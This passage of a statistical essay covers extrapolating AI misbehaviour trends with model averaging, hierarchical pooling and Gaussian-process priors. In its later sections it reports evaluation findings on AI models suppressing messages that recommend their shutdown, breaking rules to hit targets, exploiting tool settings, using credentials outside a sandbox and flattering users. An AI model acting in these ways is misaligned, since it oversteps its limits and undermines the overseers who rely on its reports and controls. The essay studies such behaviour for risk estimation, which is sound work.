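The most detailed published comparison of this kind for AI concerns capability, not misalignment. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's time-horizon results with an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. METR first estimates a time horizon for each AI model and then fits a line through the estimates. Moss fitted the item-response model and the trend in one step, so the trend estimate includes the uncertainty about each AI model's ability.

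In this analysis, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty also has a random component, because tasks of the same length can differ a lot. An increase of one standard deviation in that component makes a task as hard as one 4.7 times as long. An AI model's ability follows one of four trends by release date, plus a random component for each model. The trends are a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off.

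All four fit about equally well. Moss scored them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a statistical model predicts each result from all the others. The scores differed by at most about 6 points on a log scale, and the Brier score, a measure of the error in predicted probabilities, was 0.067 for every shape. The forecasts differ much more. These are the dates at which each shape reaches two thresholds at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals:

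| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The line and the quadratic cross the one-month threshold 10 months apart and the 125-year threshold 31 months apart. If the three shapes that reach the thresholds have equal weights and roughly normal intervals, differences between the shapes account for just under half of the variance in the crossing date at the first threshold and about 60% at the second. If the S-curve were included, the mixture would have no finite mean date, because much of its probability would be on never crossing.

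Moss also tried a curve that reaches an infinite time horizon on a definite date. The posterior distribution for that date was almost the same as the prior, so anyone who expected such a singularity in 2030 before seeing METR's data would still expect it in 2030 afterward.

The choice of trend shape affects the projected date here more than a roughly tenfold difference in measured time horizons does. Moss calculated 80% time horizons in two ways, for a task of average difficulty for its length and for a randomly chosen task of that length. The second horizon is roughly a tenth as long, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. Switching from the first definition to the second delays the projected date of a 125-year horizon by 20 months under the linear trend and 10 months under the quadratic trend. Switching from the quadratic to the linear trend delays it by about three years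 or more under either definition.

Some of Moss's choices make the intervals too narrow. Moss treats the human task times as exact, and acknowledges that this could matter a great deal. A statistician who works with METR commented that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. A bend in the trend would show up first on these longest tasks, where the evidence is weakest. The main analysis also covers only METR's newer data. A commenter from METR expected the record back to 2019 to favour the line or a slightly accelerating power law, but when Moss added the older AI models, the cross-validation scores differed by even less, about 3 points. The longer record has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

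### Weights that the data cannot settle

More data would help with only some of these choices. For example, the trend that follows the line up to x = 7 and then goes flat has the same marginal likelihood as the line (given the same priors for height and slope), so the data don't change the odds between the two shapes. Testing a thousand more AI models between x = 0 and x = 7 wouldn't change them either.

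The prior therefore determines the answer at x = 14. With even odds, the mixture has one peak near 2% and another near 15%, and its 95% interval runs from 1.3% to 27%. Less than 3% of the probability lies between 3.5% and 6.5%, so the interval's endpoints describe the prediction badly. Differences between the two shapes account for nearly 90% of the variance. The probability that the rate exceeds 5% is about 50% with even odds, and about 80% if the analyst instead gives the line a prior probability of 80%.

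A quadratic differs from a line inside the observed range, so more data can eventually separate them, but the difference is so small that this takes a great many AI models. To reduce the effect of uncertain curvature at x = 14 to ±0.5 log-odds, the developer would need about 320 models spread over the same range as the original eight, which is more than any developer has. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues for an S-curve but accepts that the data alone cannot rule out either an S-curve or an exponential.

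### How much weight a superexponential trend deserves

Because the data don't determine the weights, forecasters have argued about them on other grounds. They disagree mainly about superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton argues that it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit of METR's measurements. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, originally gave superexponential and exponential growth equal weight.

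Suppose the quadratic stands for superexponential growth and the straight line for exponential growth. Using Moss's dates, the probability of reaching a 125-year time horizon before 2031 is about 5% if the quadratic gets 5% of the weight, and about 44% if it gets 50%.

Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, wrote his first post on this soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. The trend over the previous year had been steeper than the trend over five years, and a superexponential fit projects that such steepening will continue. Hilton instead attributed the steepening to the newest AI models being reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, a technique that developers were scaling up quickly from a low base. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share of total training costs, its growth would have to slow to the pace of older methods. Another technique might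 then cause another jump, but the size of the current jump doesn't show how often jumps occur.

Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. Training an AI model on tasks twice as long should take about twice as much compute, because feedback arrives half as often, so exponential growth in compute would produce exponential growth in time horizons. He expects superexponential growth eventually, once AI systems speed up AI research enough, but he thinks current measurements contain almost no information about it. For forecasts, he recommends an exponential with wide error bars on the slope, fitted to the last year of data for a one-year forecast and the last five years for a five-year forecast.

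An AI Futures forecaster replied that he mostly agreed about the data and that the group's reasons were conceptual. People who can carry out very long projects seem to rely on general skills that work at any length, such as planning and correcting their own errors. Once an AI model has these skills, going from million-year projects to ten-million-year projects should be easier than going from one-hour projects to ten-hour projects. Hilton doubts that such skills exist in the required form. A ten-million-year project also involves combining ten very intricate million-year projects, which could be harder than doing each one separately.

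The group's second argument, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is that some future AI systems will outperform humans at tasks of every length, so the time horizon should at some point become infinite, which an exponential never does. Hilton objects that an infinite time horizon requires perfect reliability. If an AI system succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks, it will succeed at fewer than 99% of tasks that consist of ten such tasks in a row. The forecaster called this the main argument against a singularity in the trend, but found it hard to believe that an AI system at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail beyond some length. In another exchange, AI Futures Project granted that exponentials are generally much more common than superexponentials, but argued that this trend is an exception.

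Hilton's objection is convincing against an infinite time horizon, but growth can speed up for a long time without reaching one. A risk estimate depends more on how strongly growth speeds up over the next few years, and METR says there is little data on that. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the parameter that controls this speed-up in the AI Futures forecast could by itself move fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote that note, left time horizons out of his own forecast for this reason.

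New results have mostly changed estimates of the current slope. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. A steeper slope is compatible with both positions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well several trend shapes predicted unseen data. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models did best on three of four measures. This result fits Hilton's account of a single new technique better than it fits a steadily bending curve.

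Other evidence from 2026 favours superexponential growth. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* judges that progress in 50% time horizons is already well into a superexponential phase. Hilton himself has since asked whether time horizons in mathematics have grown superexponentially. He quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who had observed that the time humans need for the problems AI could solve was growing about tenfold a year, from five seconds for school arithmetic to 100 minutes for olympiad problems. Brown had projected from this trend that AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2028, but AI solved one in 2026. Hilton says that a careful study confirming the break in trend would be substantial evidence against his argument. The study would have to allow for selection, since people hear more about the problems AI solved than about those it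 failed on. A weight of 5% now looks too low, though none of this evidence determines the curvature precisely enough to justify one particular superexponential curve.

### O-ring damage at 31°F

Engineers faced the same problem in January 1986, on the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and there was good reason to think that cold made the rubber more likely to fail. The 23 earlier flights had launched at 53 to 81°F, and the next launch was planned at 31°F (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008, *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*). The planned temperature was therefore 22 degrees below an observed range that spanned 28 degrees.

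In a 1989 analysis that Draper describes, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley worked out what the data available that night could have shown. They had 138 observations, from six joints on each of 23 flights, of whether a joint's main O-ring had eroded. They fitted a straight line to the log-odds of erosion against temperature, as in the eight-model example. At 31°F, they estimated an average erosion probability of 88%, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%. They concluded that the risk of launching was unacceptable and foreseeable.

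Draper thought this interval understated the uncertainty, because it was about as narrow as if someone had tested three joints at 31°F. Lavine had reached a similar judgment in 1991 by trying other curves. When Lavine assumed only that joints fail independently and that cold never lowers the risk, the best estimate was a range from 33% to 100%.

Draper then averaged over six statistical models, giving them equal prior probability. Three used temperature alone, with different S-shaped functions to convert a straight line into a probability (the logit, or log-odds scale, the probit, and the complementary log-log). The other three added the pressure used in leak tests, added a squared temperature term, or left temperature out.

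| Statistical model | Weight after the data | Average erosion probability at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, temperature | 28% | 97% |
| Logit, temperature | 29% | 90% |
| Probit, temperature | 30% | 85% |
| Logit, temperature and pressure | 6% | 88% |
| Logit, quadratic in temperature | 6% | 54% |
| No temperature effect | 0.5% | 5% |

The fitted curves almost coincide between 53 and 81°F, except for the flat line with no temperature effect. The mixture still averages 88%, but its 90% interval runs from 33% to 100%, and its variance is more than twice that of the logit with temperature alone. About 30% of the variance comes from differences between the six shapes. Even a shape that the data have made unlikely can add much of the variance far from them. The quadratic has only 6% of the weight but contributes more than 40% of the total, because it is far from the others and has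 a wide spread of its own.

Some participants in the launch decision believed that temperature had no effect on O-ring damage. The data reduced Draper's weight for that view from 17% to 0.5%, because a flat line fits badly within the observed range. Plots reproduced in lecture material from the University of Waterloo (1995) show that leaving out the incident-free flights makes the temperature effect much harder to see. A developer would make the equivalent mistake by fitting a trend only to AI models that had misbehaved.

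Averaging did not change the decision here, since nearly all of the wider interval still implied an unacceptable risk. Knowledge from outside the data also limited how wide the interval could get. Draper argues that adding more curves would not make the risk at 31°F completely unknown, as long as all of them were consistent with the engineering judgment that cold makes failure more likely. No comparable rule exists for misalignment. More capable AI models could misbehave more often because they can do more, or less often because they better understand what developers want, so a list of shapes for a misalignment trend has to allow for both.

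### When the true shape is missing from the list

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed shapes is right. Any shape left off the list has a prior probability of zero, which data cannot raise. With more data, the weights usually concentrate on the listed shape closest to the truth within the observed range, so the interval can become narrow but miss the true value.

In Draper's other example, a working group at Stanford forecast oil prices in 1980 using ten economic models under twelve scenarios. Its main scenario implied a 90% range of about $27 to $51 a barrel for 1986. The actual price was about $13. When Draper averaged over all twelve scenarios and added forecast error, the 90% range became $20 to $92 and the 1st percentile was $14. Averaging gave a probability of about 1% to a price that had seemed impossible, but the combined forecast was still much too high because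 every scenario's average forecast was at least $29. Draper also chose the scenario probabilities and the size of the forecast errors after the outcome was known, though he found similar results with other values.

One response is stacking, which drops the assumption that one of the listed shapes is true. The analyst leaves out each observation in turn, predicts it with every shape, and chooses the weights that make the combined predictions most accurate. The resulting combination can be useful even if every shape is wrong, but the weights are chosen for accuracy inside the observed range. In the eight-model example, stacking puts 100% of the weight on the line, because the quadratic's wider intervals give it a lower score on seven of the eight points. The interval at x = 14 shrinks back to 6.5%–30.5%, which restores the overconfidence that averaging was meant to correct. Stacking also cannot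 distinguish the line from the trend that goes flat after x = 7, since the two make identical predictions for all eight points.

Cross-validation scores are also easy to over-interpret. If the analyst converted scores directly into weights, a gap of 6 points, the largest in Moss's comparison, would give one shape about 400 times the weight of another. But each score is an estimate with a standard error, and Moss reasonably counts the four shapes as tied. Fitting each shape to early AI models and scoring how well it predicts later ones would match the task more closely. With eight AI models, though, this allows only a few tests, most of them one or two doublings ahead.

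The more direct remedy is to lengthen the list. Draper suggests looking for shapes that fit the data reasonably well but have very different consequences, which in the example would mean adding the trend that goes flat. Setting the priors is difficult because equal weights are not neutral. Two of Moss's four shapes, the quadratic and the power law, turned out to accelerate, so equal weights put half of the probability on acceleration. An analyst who first divided the probability equally between straight, accelerating and levelling-off trends would put a third on acceleration. Draper's list has a similar imbalance, with three closely related entries sharing 87% of the final weight. It is better to decide first how likely each kind of behaviour beyond the data is, and then divide that probability among the curves that represent it.

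Reserving some probability for "other" shapes does not work by itself because, as Draper points out, nobody can say how much to reserve or what prediction to attach to it. A developer could give this category a very wide distribution, but the category's probability and the distribution's width would then largely determine the ends of the interval at x = 14.

For the O-rings, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz instead use a single statistical model, arguing that theory justifies its form at every temperature. This is the best solution where such a theory exists, but misalignment doesn't have one yet. A more modest option is to add a discrepancy term, an unknown smooth curve, to the chosen shape. This lets the true trend differ from every shape on the list, but the analyst still has to choose in advance how far and how quickly it can depart from the chosen one.

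## Pooling evidence from several model families

All eight AI models in the example come from one developer, but results from other developers can provide further evidence. If misbehaviour has risen with capability in several model families, a developer with only two or three tested models has some reason to expect a rise too. But if the trends differ widely between families, the interval for an untested family has to be much wider than a fit to any one family would suggest. A hierarchical statistical model estimates both the typical trend and the differences between families.

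### A line for each family

Let yᵢⱼ be the log-odds of misbehaviour for AI model i in family j, and xᵢⱼ its capability. Each family has its own straight line,

yᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ(xᵢⱼ − c) + eᵢⱼ,

where c is a fixed reference capability, such as the centre of the data, aⱼ is the family's log-odds at that point (its intercept), bⱼ is its slope, and eᵢⱼ is noise with standard deviation σ. A second layer then describes the families themselves:

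aⱼ ~ Normal(α, κ²) and bⱼ ~ Normal(β, ω²).

The intercepts come from a normal distribution with mean α and standard deviation κ, and the slopes from one with mean β and standard deviation ω. The analyst estimates these four numbers from the data, together with the individual lines.

The second layer assumes that the families are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a steeper slope from one family than from another. If there is such a reason, for example because one developer does far more safety training than the rest, the analyst can add that difference to the second layer as a predictor.

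Four invented model families have slopes of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 log-odds per doubling of the time horizon. The second family roughly matches the eight-model example, whose slope was 0.304. There are three ways to combine the families.

Complete pooling sets ω to zero and fits one slope, here 0.2, to every AI model. If each family has eight AI models with the same capability levels, average log-odds and noise as the original eight, ordinary regression gives this slope a standard error of 0.043. This is much too small because the regression treats all 32 AI models as independent evidence about the slope. Only four families show how slopes vary, and the standard error of their average slope is 0.13.

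Without pooling, the analyst fits each family separately. This is safe but wasteful for families with little data, and it provides no prediction for a fifth family.

Partial pooling estimates ω and lets the data decide how far each family should follow the others. To a good approximation, the pooled slope for family j is

wⱼ × (its own slope) + (1 − wⱼ) × (average slope), with wⱼ = ω²/(ω² + SEⱼ²),

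where SEⱼ is the standard error of the family's own slope. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It improves accuracy because an extreme slope from a handful of AI models is probably extreme partly by chance.

The standard deviation of the four slopes is 0.26. For a family with eight AI models, the standard error of its own slope is 0.03, so w is 0.99 and pooling changes almost nothing. If the family with a slope of 0.5 had only three AI models, spaced one doubling apart, w would be 0.78 and the pooled slope would be 0.43. With only two AI models, the pooled slope would be 0.34.

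Shrinkage is already used in AI evaluations. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released HiBayES, a software package for it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used this kind of hierarchical estimation to check whether ending an evaluation early changes its conclusions. It compared full runs of 2,000 trials with shortened versions and pooled the differences across tests. Shrinkage settled some verdicts that were undecided when each test was considered alone.

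### Known families, new families and the frontier

A prediction interval for the next AI model in a known family has to account only for the noise and the uncertainty about that family's line. In the eight-model example, the interval at x = 10 stays close to 2.5% to 9.4% because the family's own data already determine its slope.

The first AI model in a new family could have any intercept and any slope that the second layer allows. With J well-measured families, the variance of its prediction error is approximately

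σ² + (1 + 1/J)[κ² + ω²(x₀ − c)²].

If κ is 0.5, the 95% interval for a new family in the middle of the data, at x = 3.5, runs from about 0.1% to 4.5%, compared with 0.43% to 1.2% for the known family. At x = 10, the new family's interval runs from 0.005% to 93%.

If one family has already reached x = 14, a developer whose own models stop at x = 7 can check whether that family's trend stayed straight past x = 7. This is probably pooling's main benefit for developers behind the frontier. If no family has passed x = 7, the formula still produces an interval, but its width depends entirely on the assumption that the trends stay straight beyond that point.

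### Four slopes and an uncertain spread

Suppose that a new family's first AI model has a known misbehaviour rate of 2%. The average slope of 0.2 gives a central estimate of 7.6% seven doublings later. The standard error of the new slope is 0.26 × √(1 + 1/4), or 0.29, so over seven doublings the slope differences alone contribute a standard error of about 2.0 log-odds. Four families leave three degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, so the 95% multiplier is 3.18 and the half-width is about 6.4 log-odds. The interval runs from 0.01% to 98%.

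Part of that width comes from not knowing ω. Four slopes are so few that the 95% confidence interval for ω runs from 0.15 to 0.96. The prior on ω therefore has a large effect on the result, as three Bayesian versions of the same calculation show:

| Prior on the spread ω | Half-width (log-odds) | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal with scale 0.1 (expects similar slopes) | 3.2 | 0.35% to 66% |
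| Flat in log ω (reproduces the calculation above) | 6.4 | 0.01% to 98% |
| Flat in ω | 10.6 | 0.0002% to 99.97% |

The flat priors are poor defaults here. A prior that is flat in ω gives real weight to slopes that differ by several log-odds per doubling, even though a slope of 1 is enough to take a family from 2% to 96% in seven doublings. The prior that is flat in log ω works only because the example treats the four slopes as exact. Once they have sampling error, a spread of zero fits the data reasonably well, and this prior puts so much weight near zero that the calculation yields no valid posterior. A half-normal prior avoids both problems, but its scale is a judgment. The developer could base the scale on how much slopes vary between families in other tests of misbehaviour, and should report the interval for more than one scale.

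Testing models from the new family narrows the interval more than refining the prior does. Adding a fifth family with a typical slope would reduce the half-width only from 6.4 to about 5.5, and knowing that ω is 0.26 would reduce it to 4.0. Measuring three AI models from the new family, spaced one doubling apart, would reduce it to about 1.8 at a point seven doublings past the middle model.

### The propensity study

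*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest published attempt to pool misbehaviour data across model families. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 AI models in 11 simulated environments. Each environment gave the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down. The researchers independently varied 12 features of the environments, including whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the humans and how much filler content the environment contained.

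The study used HiBayES to fit Bayesian logistic regressions, in which the log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour are an intercept plus one effect for each feature. To look for trends, it sorted the AI models into four capability groups, based mainly on METR's time horizons, and fitted one regression to each group. Within a group, every AI model had the same feature effects but a separate intercept for each environment. The regressions therefore pooled the effects completely but did not pool the intercepts, and they used fixed priors instead of estimating a spread.

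The most consistent trend was that more capable AI models were more sensitive to goal conflict. Much of this trend came from one environment, in which a user asks the AI model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification instead. This counted as unsanctioned behavior, although the motive may have been harmless. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly in the top two capability groups.

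Partial pooling would have limited the influence of that one environment. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a version in which each AI model has its own sensitivity to each feature, and its sensitivity in a particular environment varies around that value. Thousands of samples from one environment would then count as a single data point about the AI model. The researchers judged that this needed many more environments than they could build, so they instead reweighted the data to give every AI model equal weight and variations on one scenario less.

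The effect of filler content varied by developer rather than by capability. Filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's AI models, reduced it in Meta's, barely changed it in Google's and had mixed effects in OpenAI's, so an average across these families would not describe any of them well.

Developer and capability are also hard to separate in this sample. All three Meta models are in the lowest group, all three Google models are in the second, and the top two groups contain only Anthropic and OpenAI models. A difference between groups may therefore be a difference between developers. Only two families span more than one group, so a hierarchical model with a slope for each family would have only two slopes for estimating how much slopes vary between families.

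Rare behaviour makes this problem worse, because a model with no incidents in an environment provides almost no information about what raises its rate there. GPT-5, for example, never misbehaved in 10 of the 11 environments. Järviniemi and colleagues say their findings on trends and on differences between models "should not be viewed as conclusive", citing large differences in capability, training and base rates.

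### Slopes with opposite signs

One of the invented slopes was negative because real model families seem to move in opposite directions. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested AI models in 40 workplace scenarios where the easiest way to hit a performance target was to break an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario had two versions, one in which the model was told to hit the target and one in which it was only rewarded for doing so. A panel of AI judges decided whether the model had broken the rules deliberately.

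OpenAI's gpt-oss got worse with size, from 28.8% of runs at 20 billion parameters to 36.2% at 120 billion (+0.34 in log-odds). Alibaba's Qwen3.6 got better, from 43.8% of runs at 27 billion parameters to 28.8% for the much larger Max-Preview (−0.66 in log-odds).

Compared run by run, the larger gpt-oss failed ten runs that the smaller one had passed and passed four that the smaller one had failed. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so the true slope for gpt-oss could be zero. The larger Qwen failed one run that the smaller one had passed and passed 13 that the smaller one had failed, a split at least as uneven as chance would produce about 0.2% of the time. Both percentages treat the two versions of a scenario as independent, which makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. The evidence that the two slopes differ is therefore stronger than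 the evidence that gpt-oss gets worse with size.

Li and colleagues suggest that the increase occurred because greater ability made new violations possible and safety training did not keep up. The larger gpt-oss model investigated its environment more thoroughly, read the source code of its tools and found settings it could exploit, while the smaller one ran the tools with their defaults and accepted the output. The larger Qwen model may have had better safety training, since the comparison depends on both versions having had the same training, which cannot be confirmed. Two models per family are too few to show whether either trend is linear.

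### Training changes as generation effects

Developers change their training methods between generations, and such a change can move the misbehaviour rate whatever happens to capability. A hierarchical model can represent this with an extra term,

yᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ(xᵢⱼ − c) + u_g + eᵢⱼ,

where u_g is a shift common to the AI models of generation g. The shifts have their own distribution, with a spread that the analyst estimates. A prediction for an AI model from a new generation has to include a new, unknown shift.

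The shift can be very large. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what an AI model can reach), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). This is a drop of 3.0 log-odds. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports improvements in coding and reasoning over the same period, so if the rate rose with capability, it should have gone up. Even if the log-odds fell by 0.1 with each doubling of a family's time horizon, a drop this large would take 30 doublings. A change in training explains it much better than any smooth capability trend.

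Comparable shifts in other families have been smaller. Li and colleagues compared nine AI models with their predecessors on the same scenarios and found that the rate fell in five cases and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases. xAI's Grok rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and OpenAI's GPT from 6.3% to 21.2%. Claude Opus fell to zero, so its change in log-odds is not finite. The other eight changes have a standard deviation of 0.67 in log-odds, part of which is sampling noise. A 95% prediction interval for another such change runs from about −1.5 to +1.8. The Mythos drop lies far outside this interval, although the tests differ. A distribution with thicker tails than the normal would be safer for these shifts.

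If each AI model in the eight-model example had its own training recipe, the scatter around the line would already include the generation effect. The interval is more likely to be too narrow if the eight models shared a recipe and the next model uses a different one. Adding a shift with a standard deviation of 0.67 to account for the new recipe would widen the interval at x = 10 from 2.5–9.4% to about 0.9–22%.

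A single shift for a whole generation may also be too simple. In one of the propensity study's environments, the AI model handles a company's email. Claude Opus 4.1 misbehaved there in 78% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 6%, yet both said they suspected a test in about 69% of the runs checked. Among Anthropic's smaller models, the rate rose from 14% for Haiku 3.5 to 89% for Haiku 4.5. These changes are −4.0 and +3.8 log-odds, so no common shift for the 4.5 generation could fit both. The analyst would need separate shifts for each lineage, and the data rarely contain enough AI models to estimate them.

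A change from one model generation to the next can also reverse in the following one. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini from 1 to 5 on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43, the 2.5 generation was clearly worse, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash in the 2.5 generation (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly less so in the 3.0 generation (1.46 against 1.53). Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was also the main judge, so its own score deserves some caution. Still, a trend fitted to the first two generations would have predicted the third badly.

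A rate can also shift without any change to the AI model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, reduced how often Claude models reached outside it by up to 96%. A 96% cut would lower a 25% rate to 1%, a drop of 3.5 in log-odds. They also distinguish reaching outside the sandbox from the misaligned behaviour that sometimes follows. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but the misaligned behaviour has become much rarer. A developer pooling results has to use the same setup and definition throughout, or differences in testing will be mistaken for differences between model families or generations.

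### METR's shared slope

The best direct evidence for pooling is about capability. METR normally fits each AI model with its own slope, which describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the fit included a penalty that mistakenly pulled every slope towards zero, and removing it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. METR also tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead. Predictions for held-out task families kept improving as the pull got stronger, and a single slope for all AI models did best on both measures of accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

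Fitting a separate slope for each AI model predicted less accurately than a shared slope because it added more error than it removed by capturing real differences between the models. But METR tested only predictions for AI models already in the data, on other tasks of broadly similar length. The result therefore supports pooling within that range, and not for new AI models or for tasks longer than any in the suite.

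A difference in slope that is too small to distinguish from noise among the tested AI models can still greatly change predictions far outside the tested range. An analyst who chose complete pooling because it predicted held-out results best could therefore get an interval at x = 14 that is much too narrow. The misbehaviour slopes of gpt-oss and Qwen also seem to differ more than METR's slopes do, so it is safer to estimate the spread in slopes than to assume it is zero, even if complete pooling scores better in cross-validation.

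### A bend that no family has reached

Adding families narrows the interval without testing whether the trend stays straight. With 40 families instead of four and the same spread of slopes, the half-width seven doublings out would fall from 6.4 to 3.7, even if none of the 40 had passed x = 7. The hierarchical model treats departures from the average line as independent between families, so they partly cancel out as families are added, but a bend shared by every family would not cancel.

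Such a shared bend is plausible because developers train on similar data and adopt one another's methods. Greater capability could also cause one, for example if AI models above some level can find loopholes that weaker ones miss, as the larger gpt-oss did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly based on experience with earlier AI models, but lists as a limitation that propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The most capable family would reach such a change first, so its developer could not learn about it from other developers' results.

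## Gaussian-process priors on the trend

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. It lets the trend bend at any capability level, including levels no model family has reached. The analyst doesn't have to list the possible shapes beforehand, only decide how far and how quickly the trend might bend. This decision largely controls how fast the interval widens beyond the data.

### The mean function and the kernel

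A random curve f is a Gaussian process if its values at any finite set of capability levels have a joint normal distribution. Two functions define it. The mean function m(x) gives the expected height of the curve at x before any data. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and so controls how far the curve typically strays from its mean and how closely its values at two capability levels agree. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

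k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where s is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the length scale. Points much closer together than ℓ have almost the same value, and points several length scales apart are almost independent.

Suppose a developer has measured the log-odds y of misbehaviour for n AI models, with independent normal noise of variance σ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the tested capability levels, k₀ the vector of kernel values between those levels and a new level x₀, and **m** the vector of prior means at the tested levels. The posterior distribution of f(x₀) is then normal, with

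mean = m(x₀) + k₀ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − **m**)

variance = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k₀.

The prediction is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the gaps between the observations and their prior means. Its variance is the prior variance minus the part that the data from the tested AI models explain. A prediction interval for a new AI model uses this variance plus σ², which accounts for that model's own noise.

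The measurements y do not appear in the variance. For fixed kernel settings, the interval's width depends only on where the tested AI models lie on the capability axis, so eight points with a sharp bend give the same width as eight points on a straight line at the same capability values. Analysts usually estimate s, ℓ and σ from the data, and the measurements then affect the width through those estimates.

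### A prediction that falls back to the prior mean

With a length scale of 3 doublings, the correlation ρ between f at a tested level and f at a new one is 0.61 at distance 3 and 0.07 at distance 7. A single noise-free observation leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the prior variance unexplained, which is 63% at distance 3 and 99.6% at distance 7. The interval therefore reaches nearly its full prior width by distance 7 and hardly widens beyond that. The prediction also moves back toward the prior mean, keeping 61% of the observation's departure from that mean at distance 3 and only 7% at distance 7.

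This can be dangerous when the risk trend is rising. One fit to the eight-model example uses a constant prior mean equal to the average of the data (0.71% as a rate), a prior standard deviation of 1 log-odds, a length scale of 3 and noise of 0.2. It predicts a rate of 1.8% at x = 10, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 7.1%, but only 0.8% at x = 14, with an interval from 0.1% to 5.7%.

This analysis predicts that an AI model with a time horizon 128 times as long as that of the last tested model will misbehave less than half as often as that model, which misbehaved 2.2% of the time. The whole interval at x = 14 lies below the one from the straight-line fit, which started at 6.5%. The predicted fall comes entirely from the constant mean, a common default in Gaussian-process software, and nothing in the data suggests it.

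### How fast the variance grows

With other kernels, the variance never levels off. A Wiener process is the continuous version of a random walk, in which the curve's changes over separate stretches are independent. Its variance at distance d from the last known point is qd, where q sets the size of the random changes. In an integrated Wiener process, the slope follows a Wiener process and the curve is smooth. If the value and slope at the edge of the data are known, the curve's variance is qd³/3.

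| Kernel | Prediction beyond the data | Variance at distance 3 | Variance at distance 7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 3, one observation | Returns to the prior mean | 0.63 s² | 0.996 s² | 1.6 |
| Wiener process | Stays at the last level | 3q | 7q | 2.3 |
| Integrated Wiener process | Continues at the last slope | 9q | 114q | 12.7 |

The q in the last row describes changes in slope, so it is not comparable with the q above it. The intervals widen by factors of about 1.3, 1.5 and 3.6 between the two distances. An uncertain slope makes the variance of a regression line grow with the square of the distance, and an uncertain curvature makes it grow with the fourth power. The variance of the integrated Wiener process grows at a rate between these two.

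The kernel also moves the centre of the interval. At x = 14 in the example, the three kernels give central predictions below 1%, near 2% and near 15%. An analyst who picks a kernel is therefore taking a position, perhaps without noticing, on whether misbehaviour will fall back, level off or keep rising. An analyst who averages over a fixed list of shapes makes the same choice through the weights.

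### Why the observed range is little help

A smooth curve can look straight across the observed range and still bend a long way soon after. For an integrated Wiener process over a range of length L, the curve's average squared departure from its best-fitting line is qL³/420. At a distance L past the end of the range, its expected squared departure from its tangent at the end of the range is qL³/3, which is 140 times larger.

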